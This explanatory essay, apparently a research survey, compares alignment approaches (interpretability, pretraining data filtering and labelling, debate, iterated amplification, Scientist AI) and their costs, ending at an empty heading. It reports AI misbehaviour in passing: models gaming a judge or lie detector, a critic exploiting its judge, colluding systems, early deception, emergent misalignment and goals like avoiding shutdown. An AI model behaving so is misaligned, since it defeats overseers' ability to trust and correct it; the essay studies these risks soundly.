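Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argued that a developer who makes a model behave well without knowing why cannot tell when the method will stop working. In Gao's view, full understanding would give some warning and would be more likely to carry over to systems unlike today's.

Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace part of a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of this test, so researchers use weaker versions and gradually make them harder. As evidence of progress, Gao pointed to a 2022 study that needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team had since explained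 behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But it had done so in models specially trained to be easier to understand, and nobody had yet shown that the approach works on an ordinary large model.

One reader objected that no one could hold every detail of a large model in mind, so full understanding might be impossible. Another defended the ambitious programme, arguing that simpler signals become less reliable when developers use them in training. If a developer trains a model until a lie detector stops going off, the model may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes part of this point, warning that a detector could score perfectly on a proxy task by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now".

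*In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), by the computer scientist David Bau, compares the pragmatic turn to glassmaking in Venice. In Bau's account, craftsmen around 1600 were grinding lenses for spectacles, which were extremely useful. Galileo used similar lenses to make a telescope and impressed the Senate by spotting distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader replied that Galileo was not idly curious, since he already wanted to know whether the earth went round the sun. Bau agreed and revised the text.

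Galileo's example also fits the pragmatists' advice better than Bau suggests. Galileo built his first telescope within days and could see fairly quickly whether it showed anything new. The pragmatists' advice is harder to defend for research that needs years before anyone can tell whether it is working, because a two-week limit would probably end it.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different worry. Work on a model's internals takes extra effort, and it will often lose if people judge it only by whether it beats prompting or fine-tuning on some task. Researchers will then drop projects that taught them something about the model but did not improve the task score. The risk is real, though the team also allows proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting how a model will react to a change in its prompt.

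### What a quick test can miss

The field changed course fairly quickly in response to practical tests. Google DeepMind changed its priorities about 17 months after Anthropic's 2023 paper. Researchers could have run most of the comparisons sooner, since linear probes are well known and take little compute. The delay came largely because most researchers concentrated for a long time on reconstruction error, even though performance on a practical task was also quick to measure.

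Researchers could also move away from sparse autoencoders easily, because few products depended on them and the same skills were useful for work on probes and steering. A team that runs a power station or a post-training pipeline has much more to lose by switching.

But researchers who use a proxy task are also choosing tractability. The task lets them compare methods that already work to some degree on present models, which favours mature methods and problems that have already appeared. A negative result is good evidence against using a method now, but weaker evidence about what the method could become. Smith and colleagues admitted that they could not easily tell the fixable faults of sparse autoencoders from the fundamental ones.

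Future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of readable text, and the team at Google DeepMind considers detecting deception in such models extremely important. But nobody knows what those models will look like, so the team thinks the problem is hard to study productively and generally recommends waiting for better examples. Waiting avoids years of work on the wrong kind of system, but researchers may have little time to develop a method once the right kind arrives.

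## Alignment during pretraining: a method whose experiments are slow and expensive

Researchers can test a probe or a sparse autoencoder on a model that already exists. Techniques that change pretraining are much harder to test, because researchers have to train a new model for each version. One such technique did very well in a small study in early 2023, but developers kept relying mainly on post-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes post-training as the primary stage for safety work.

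### Three ways to change what a model learns

Pretraining text includes insults, private addresses and bad code, and developers usually wait until post-training to discourage a model from reproducing them. Researchers working on pretraining alignment try to teach the model better behaviour from the start.

Suppose the pretraining text includes a web page with a good explanation of vaccines and an abusive comment below it. Developers could filter the data by deleting the comment. They could label the page, with a "good" marker before the explanation and a "bad" marker before the comment, and have the finished model write only what would follow a "good" marker. Or they could leave the page alone and add new pages in which people respond calmly to abuse.

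Filtering is the simplest of these, but a model trained without abusive text may not recognise abuse. Labelling keeps the abusive text and marks it as abusive. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a wordier version, which inserts short judgements about whether the preceding passage was safe.

### The 2023 experiment

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five methods for getting small models, with 124 million weights, to produce less offensive text, fewer personal details such as phone numbers, and Python code that follows the standard style guide. For each aim, a program gave every sentence or line *x*_i of the training text a score *R*(*x*_i).

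Ordinary pretraining maximises log π(*x*), where π(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the text. The five methods change this in different ways:

- Filtering drops documents with a low average score.
- Conditional training maximises log π(*c*₁, *x*₁, *c*₂, *x*₂, …), where each *c*_i is a "good" or "bad" marker for the passage after it.
- Unlikelihood training makes the words in low-scoring passages less probable.
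- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each passage's log probability by e^(*R*(*x*_i)/β), so that high-scoring passages count for more.
- Advantage-weighted regression does much the same, but first subtracts the score that the model expected.

Conditional training worked best overall. It cut the average toxicity score of the model's text by 92 percent, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. The model did about as well as an ordinary one on language tests but worse on a programming test. Filtering also reduced unwanted output a lot, but on two of the three tasks it harmed general ability more than any other method did. The two regression methods helped only slightly.

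Korbak and colleagues tested whether developers could get the same result by fixing the model later. They took ordinary models that were 50 or 90 percent of the way through pretraining and used the scores only for the rest. For personal details, conditional training gave a final score of 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 from the halfway point, and 0.0023 from the 90 percent point, where lower is better. An automated attacker got as much personal information from a fine-tuned model in one round as it got in ten rounds from the model trained with markers throughout.

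The comparison favored later fixes in one way, because it gave fine-tuning a larger share of training than the less than 2 percent that developers normally used. But it covered only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers had also tried reinforcement learning, but left it out because it performed worse. First attempts at PPO can easily go wrong, so the study does not show that conditional training beats RLHF done well. The same programs scored the training text and the results, so the models may have partly learned to produce bad text that those programs fail to detect.

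### What one experiment costs

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the computing time used to pretrain and fine-tune a model with 6.9 billion weights. One pretraining run took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 high-end GPUs. Fine-tuning the model on 305 million tokens took about 34 GPU-hours, or 17 hours on two similar GPUs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the pretraining would cost about $31,000 and the fine-tuning about $68.

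The ratio of 460 is rough. The fine-tuning was an attack meant to undo a safeguard, though a developer's own fine-tuning uses the same kind of computation. The 17 hours may also cover more than one attack, and reinforcement learning can take much longer than this fine-tuning did. But a similar gap would be hard to avoid, because pretraining uses much more text than fine-tuning.

| Experiment | Size of model | Computation |
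|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, Korbak and colleagues | 124 million weights | about 1/9,000 of the run below |
| Pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 15,632 GPU-hours |
| Fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | about 34 GPU-hours |
| Pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues | 32 billion | roughly 1.2 million GPU-hours |

The first figure assumes that computation is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. The last assumes that the whole cluster of 1,024 chips was busy for all 47 days.

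Almost any university group could have afforded to repeat the 2023 study, but its 124-million-weight models could hardly hold a conversation. Even much larger models may be too weak for a good test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) spent about 20,000 GPU-hours on each 6.9-billion-weight model. These models could not carry out long tasks with tools, so the team had to measure their behaviour with two-option questions. They also could not afford to repeat runs with different random starting points to see how much of the result was luck. A post-training researcher can download a far more capable model, test it on realistic tasks, and repeat the experiment several times.

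Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow. She thought companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could easily do it, but that they reveal very little about their pretraining. Cost is therefore a good explanation for why academics did so little of this research, but a poor one if companies also did little. Tice and colleagues say free software and datasets from several organisations have dramatically lowered the barrier to entry, although they still needed donated computing time.

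### Other reasons to stay with post-training

In 2023 the best evidence for conditional training came from models about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, so a developer could reasonably doubt that it would apply to large models. Later results suggest that filtering, at least, works better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text from the training data of models spanning two orders of magnitude in scale. The effect grew with scale, and the largest filtered models were as weak at medicine as ordinary models trained with about 7,000 times less computation.

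Post-training is also more flexible. A company that changes its mind about what a chatbot should refuse can rerun it within days, while a rule built into the pretraining text stays until the next model. One base model may also have to serve both schoolchildren and virologists, which is a bigger problem for filtering than for labelling because a labelled model still learns from all the text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that filters could let the model look up the missing information in a database when it is working for trusted users.

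Most importantly, companies may not have noticed a problem that pretraining would solve. In 2023 they mainly wanted models that followed instructions politely, and RLHF already produced those. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that after ordinary safety fine-tuning, models with and without special pretraining all resisted almost every harmful request. The special pretraining made a difference only after the models were trained further on harmless mathematics problems. A company that tested only its finished chatbot would have seen no benefit from the more expensive method.

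Post-training might also be the stage that matters most. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that supervised fine-tuning causes many of the safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini models. But they also found that deleting the bad examples from the fine-tuning data often fails to remove the behaviour, so post-training isn't always easy to correct either.

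Developers had always paid some attention to pretraining data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company was already removing graphic and explicit images from its image generator's training data in 2022. A filter for obviously unwanted material is much easier to add to an existing pipeline than a new training objective.

### The return of filtering

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights and rated the harmfulness of the training text from 0 to 5. They rewrote the passages rated 1 to 3 to explain the context and dangers. From the worst passages they made conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned these conversations into educational articles about why the requests were wrong. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful text and had the finished model avoid continuations likely to lead to the tag.

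To see which steps mattered, they added them one at a time and measured how often harmful requests succeeded after the extra mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only passages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten passages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

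Filtering alone made the model slightly worse, perhaps because its training data contained no examples of what it was supposed to refuse. Part of the last improvement may come from how the finished model avoids the tag, which also means that generating each answer takes more compute. But introducing the tags only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30 percent, so including them in pretraining clearly helped.

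Filtering worked much better for O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, which removed about 8 percent of the pretraining text. The model's accuracy on harmless questions about related biology fell from 43 to 35 percent, where guessing would give 25, and its performance on other subjects stayed about the same. The model also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant papers, whereas attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

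The filtered model could still use dangerous information included in its prompt. A post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics, helped prevent this. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in its prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation for the two opposite results. A model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, so deleting those documents keeps the model from learning it. But a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost anywhere, because these don't depend on particular facts. They tested this on Maini and colleagues' filter-only model, which was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. Both models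 were small, but the explanation fits the evidence so far. If it is right, filtering works well for limiting what people can do with a model but rather poorly for giving it good intentions.

Filtering may not permanently remove even knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed virus proteins from the training data of models that work with proteins instead of words. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viruses, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored their performance for about $80 of computing. These are specialised models, and an attacker needs the right data, which may be much harder to collect for a chatbot. The result still matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason it is safe to release a model's weights, as AISI's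 *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) points out.

Companies now say that they filter dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data. OpenAI said it did this for the open-weight model it released in August 2025, and Anthropic has described using a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. O'Brien and colleagues complained that the announcements they had seen didn't explain precisely what the companies removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

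### Stories about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues studied intentions more directly. The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them may come to expect AI assistants to do the same. To test this, they pretrained four models that differed only in their text about AI. For two of them, about 1 percent of the training data was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves either well or badly.

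The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Some scenarios came from articles that had also inspired the synthetic documents, and others came from textbooks that had not.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
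| Extra stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding the good stories helped far more than removing the existing text did, and the advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Training on the stories lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by up to 4 percentage points, a fairly small loss.

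Adding the good stories only in the last 1 percent of training gave 15.2 percent bad choices after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent for adding them throughout. This is the most useful finding for the cost of future research, because the last 1 percent is only about a billion tokens. If computation is proportional to text, training on them takes fewer than 40 GPU-hours, about as much as the fine-tuning run in the cost comparison. Researchers call this approach midtraining when it comes between the main pretraining and post-training, and they can apply it to a model that somebody else has pretrained.

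OpenAI soon tried it on a much more capable model. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak, who had led the 2023 study, and his colleagues used 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents to train a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They gave one copy good stories, another bad stories and a third neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks.

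The copies differed in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but by less than in the original study. The difference mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. The copy trained on good stories and the one trained on bad stories did about equally well in conversation, and the latter did better on one test of concern for human well-being. All three models had similar average scores when working as agents. Both kinds of story somewhat improved behaviour in conversation, so training on text about alignment may have helped regardless of what the AI in the story did.

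This is a serious negative result, but not quite a failed replication, because OpenAI used relatively few documents, left out safety training, and did not add the stories during the main pretraining. The researchers chose midtraining because it was "easier to derisk than pretraining interventions and therefore more likely to be adopted". Their explanation is unusually direct evidence that tractability influences which techniques researchers test.

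Other kinds of document may work better. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used texts that discuss the written specification of how a model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning developed different values, depending on which specification their texts discussed, and the method substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the evidence on whether such effects survive later training is mixed. The effects seem weaker when a model has to resist active pressure, and they seem sensitive to details of the training.

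### Was the delay a mistake?

The delay in filtering dangerous knowledge about weapons out of pretraining data probably did little harm. The method works fairly well, and a large company could have afforded to test it in 2023. But leading developers only began to warn around 2025 that their models might soon give real help to novices who wanted to build such weapons, so earlier filtering would have prevented little. Some companies may also have been filtering before they said so.

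The evidence does not settle the question for good behaviour. Starting with post-training was sensible because it was cheap, flexible and good enough for the products of the time. The scarcity of public work following up the 2023 result at a moderate scale is harder to defend, since a run like O'Brien and colleagues' costs a large company almost nothing. Whether such work would have led to safer models depends on whether the effects last through extensive reinforcement learning, and nobody has published a test of that on a large model whose pretraining was changed from the start.

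Midtraining makes this research much more tractable, but it could mislead people about full pretraining, the more expensive method. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites work in which earlier safety training produced more robust models. If that holds for large models, midtraining could fail where full pretraining would have succeeded. Tice and colleagues found little difference between adding stories early and adding them late, which makes such a failure less likely. However, their models had not gone through the reinforcement learning that seemed to erase the effect at OpenAI.

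## Debate, iterated amplification and Scientist AI: proposals with high expected costs

Unlike changes to the pretraining text, debate, iterated amplification and Scientist AI would alter how a model is trained. Debate and iterated amplification belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Scientist AI is an attempt to build a system with no goals of its own. All three look expensive, but they are meant for situations where RLHF would probably fail because people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones.

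### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, who picks a winner, and reinforcement learning then makes winning arguments more common. A judge who could not check a 2,000-line program may still be able to check the one line that a debater says is wrong. The method depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood.

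In the original theory, both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have needed an impossible amount of computation to find the winning argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

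Obfuscated arguments are a harder problem. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure there is a mistake but cannot point to it. A judge who checks one step at random has a 99.9 percent chance of missing it.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and other researchers changed the rules to deal with this. One debater, the prover, breaks the argument into steps. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each step, which the prover can challenge as too high or too low. In the example, the estimator could give every step 99.9 percent, and the prover would have no good challenge because it doesn't know which step is wrong. If we treat the steps as independent, the 1,000 steps together support the conclusion with a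 probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

Unfortunately, an estimator could give the same probabilities for 1,000 correct steps. The method therefore needs stable arguments, meaning that slightly different probabilities for the steps would not change the conclusion much. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but a true argument may also lose.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes simpler rules that handle the same class of stable problems. The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on another theory paper, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

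*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to establish, besides good debate rules, to show that a model is safe. The model must have become good at debating, and this skill must make it mostly honest. It must also stay honest once people use it, and they must use it only where some mistakes are tolerable. The last condition excludes, at least for now, any use in which a single wrong answer could be catastrophic.

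### What the experiments have found

Experiments on debate are slow partly because they need judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. On related questions, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, but the change was not statistically significant.

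The researchers also ran more than 40 experiments with weaker language models as judges, and the results ranged from significant improvements to declines. Using AI judges makes research on debate much more tractable, but the range of results suggests that AI judges may be a poor guide to how well debate would work with human judges.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model solved a problem and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The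 solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic got the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent. Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without a critic, and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained the model with a program that checked its answers. Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45 percent, of the gap in peak accuracy between the judge alone and a perfect check.

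A gain of 2 points is small, but it matters that the accuracy lasts. In most areas where developers would want to use debate, they have no program to check the answers, so they cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting it to 150 words, but they think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. That limit may be tolerable for a mathematics problem but far too low for explaining a fault in a large program. In a similar experiment by another group, the critic still misled the judge with spurious objections.

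This is good evidence that debate can help a weak judge, at least on problems with definite answers. Earlier results were less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues recount that debate between humans did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in 2022 experiments, and that a 2023 study found debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success in all four games fell as the overseen system got stronger.

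Training with debate takes longer than training with a judge alone. Kenton and colleagues had to cut each training step to a quarter of its size to keep the two roles in balance, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. If the judges were human, the developer would also have to pay them to read long arguments. But a model trained with debate does not need to hold one for every question, so most of the extra expense could come before release. The expense would continue after release if the developer kept training the model to keep it honest, as the UK researchers' safety case assumes.

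### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model on questions that nobody can answer or judge directly. People also call it iterated distillation and amplification. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the steps:

1. A person splits a hard question into simpler ones.
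2. The current model answers the simpler questions.
3. The person combines its answers into an answer to the hard question.
4. A new, more powerful model learns to give that answer directly.
5. The new model answers the simpler questions in the next round.

Suppose a model can check one invoice for signs of fraud. A person could use it on ten invoices, combine the results into a judgement about a supplier, and then train a second model to make such judgements directly. The person could use the second model on ten suppliers to judge a department, then train a third model to judge departments and use it on ten of them to judge the whole company. These three rounds are enough to answer a question that depends on 1,000 invoices, and the person never looks at more than ten answers at a time.

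Mistakes can multiply in the same way. If each simple answer has a 99 percent chance of being right and the combined answer depends on all ten being right, the combined answer is right 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent, of the time. After another round, it is right 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, of the time. A careful person might notice some of the mistakes, and some questions can be answered correctly despite a few, but the method needs either very reliable answers or some way to correct mistakes.

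Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification only on small algorithmic problems that a short program could split into parts. For realistic questions, researchers need people to work through many examples and a model good enough to answer the parts. OpenAI's work on summarising whole books split up the task in a similar way, but Dung and Mai knew of no state-of-the-art system that developers had trained by iterated amplification. They attribute this to the cost of having a person split up every task. They also suspect that the method has a ceiling, because splitting tasks may eventually become too complex for people. A developer who used it could therefore pay more and end up with a less capable model.

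### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio believes that training a model to imitate people, as in pretraining, or to please them, as in RLHF, can give it goals nobody chose, such as avoiding shutdown. A Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that a statement is true. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build one.

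The developers would first rewrite the training text. For example, they would replace a web page's claim that the earth is flat with a statement that somebody made this claim. Only things like mathematical proofs, the outputs of programs and direct measurements would count as facts. The system would then learn to explain the data, and whenever it explained why somebody made a claim, it would have to consider whether the claim was true. A user could later ask it how probable it is that the earth is flat, rather than what a person would write about it.

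Training would score the system only on how well it explained data the developers had already collected, and never on the effects of its answers. Bengio and his colleagues call this property consequence invariance. It would leave the system with no incentive to flatter people. The system could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an answer, or another AI system's action, would cause harm. Separate software would block anything too risky.

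Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They sort all the predictors that training might produce into bands by how well they fit the training objective, and prove that, under certain assumptions,

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

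Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that *C* is small because training does not reward harm. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. The result also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. Finally, they list what rewriting the training text must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it.

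The mathematical guarantee applies only if developers train the model from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a full-scale model would cost billions of dollars. LawZero plans two cheaper kinds of experiment first. It could train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch, but they would be too weak to compete with leading models. Or it could fine-tune a larger existing model, which would be more capable and easier to scale up but would not have the guarantee.

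Fine-tuning experiments are also hard to interpret. Bengio reported that most of the freely available models his team had tried did worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. If so, a drop in scores would not show that the new method had made a model less capable.

LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the time of the interview. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so the evidence for the method is still mainly theoretical.

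Bengio does not expect a finished Scientist AI to cost much more to train than an ordinary model of the same size, and thinks it might even reason better. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that companies would then be investing in it already. Bengio replied that the companies had not seen the mathematics yet, and that competition keeps them focused on small changes to their current methods. This is only one side's account, but if he is right, companies might not try the method even though they could afford to. LawZero is developing the guardrail first partly because companies could add it to their existing systems, which Bengio thinks makes them much more likely to adopt it.

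### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai compare these three proposals with four techniques that have lower expected costs. These include RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. Researchers hope the strong model will learn what the labels were meant to teach and outperform the supervisor. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found that strong models often outperform their supervisors, but not on every task. This happened more when the researchers also trained the strong model to give weight to its own predictions.

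In representation engineering, researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes examples of a concept such as honesty, find the pattern that goes with the concept, and strengthen or weaken that pattern. One way to find the pattern is difference in means, the simple method that did well at detecting concepts in tests of sparse autoencoders. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues combined with data filtering, belongs to the same family of methods.

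Dung and Mai consider seven conditions in which a technique might not provide safety:

- **Safety tax:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique.
- **Capability growth:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception:** models learn to fake good behaviour early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other work together against people.
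- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training makes a model misbehave much more widely, as happened when researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- **Bad generalization:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the table of their ratings, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable.

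| Technique | Safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
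| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have identical ratings, except that RLHF is not vulnerable to collusion, because people provide the feedback. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses apart from their cost.

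### Why shared failures matter

If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, all ten fail together in one in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, and in 10 percent of cases when their failures are perfectly correlated. Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. Suppose each still fails 10 percent of the time, but in 1 percent of cases something defeats all of them at once, such as a model that is very good at deceiving people, and their failures are otherwise independent.

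| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% shared cause | All fail, if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

With the shared cause of failure, the first three safeguards provide nearly all the possible benefit. Even with all ten, the risk is a hundred million times higher than it would be if they failed independently. Adding an eleventh safeguard that failed half the time, but independently of the others, would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, while adding another hundred of the original kind would leave it at 1 percent. This is why Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in conditions where few others do, even over more reliable ones.

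The calculation assumes that a developer can use all the safeguards together. Dung and Mai think that RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering are easy to combine. Debate and iterated amplification fit less well, because they are designed for a model that learns its abilities and values in the same process, whereas in standard training most abilities come from pretraining. Scientist AI needs entirely different training, although a company could run one as a separate guardrail. The techniques that would add the most protection may therefore be the hardest to combine with the others.

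Dung and Mai were especially interested in combining debate with representation engineering, since the only weakness the two share in the table is bad generalization. They called for research on fitting debate into the standard training sequence. Ten months later, Kenton and colleagues reported training debaters from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so at least adding debate after that stage looks feasible.

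### Are the cheap techniques really weaker?

Excluding the safety tax itself, the four techniques with a low safety tax have an average of 4.75 weaknesses each, compared with 0.5 for Scientist AI and iterated amplification. The difference is large, but it is based on a few judgements, some of which are inconsistent.

Dung and Mai's table shows iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they explain in the text that the AI systems working on different parts of a task might deceive people or collude. They also conclude that capability growth is a failure mode for Scientist AI, which the table marks as unclear. If the text is right, the average number of failure modes for these two techniques rises from 0.5 to 2. They would still look better than the techniques with low expected costs, but by less.

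Three of the four cheap techniques (RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization) learn from somebody's judgements, so the four are also not separate pieces of evidence. The fourth, representation engineering, is just as cheap and has only two weaknesses, while debate probably costs more than any of the four and has five. The analysis is therefore better evidence that techniques which learn from judgements fail together than that cheap techniques are generally weak.

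However, representation engineering may be worse than its rating. Dung and Mai included only failure modes that could affect many kinds of technique, which makes sense for studying how failures overlap. But a technique can also fail for reasons of its own. Representation engineering fails if a model has no stable internal pattern for the behaviour that researchers want to change, and the table has no column for this. In the AxBench tests, methods that steered models through their activations did much worse than prompting. A technique that often has too little effect is not a strong safeguard, even if few other techniques fail in the same way.

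### Faults that nobody has had a chance to find

Dung and Mai give RLHF a "yes" for emergent misalignment because researchers observed it in models trained with RLHF. They give Scientist AI a "no" because they see no particular reason to expect it in a system trained so differently. That guess is reasonable, but nobody could have tested it because no such system existed.

People tend to find faults in proposals as they work on them. Researchers recognised the problem of obfuscated arguments only after they began studying debate, and Kenton and colleagues saw the critic overwhelm the judge only when they began training. A team that built a Scientist AI would probably find a comparable problem. Rewriting the training text is an obvious candidate, since the method has to work on billions of pages.

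Some of the ratings depend less on experience. For example, a system that never learns from people's approval cannot learn to exploit it, even if nobody has built one. Experiments can also confirm a rating. Dung and Mai rated AI feedback as vulnerable to capability growth because nobody had shown that it works when the judge is much weaker than the model. Kenton and colleagues found that, in the version without a critic, a weaker judge did become unreliable as training went on.

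### A safe method that nobody uses

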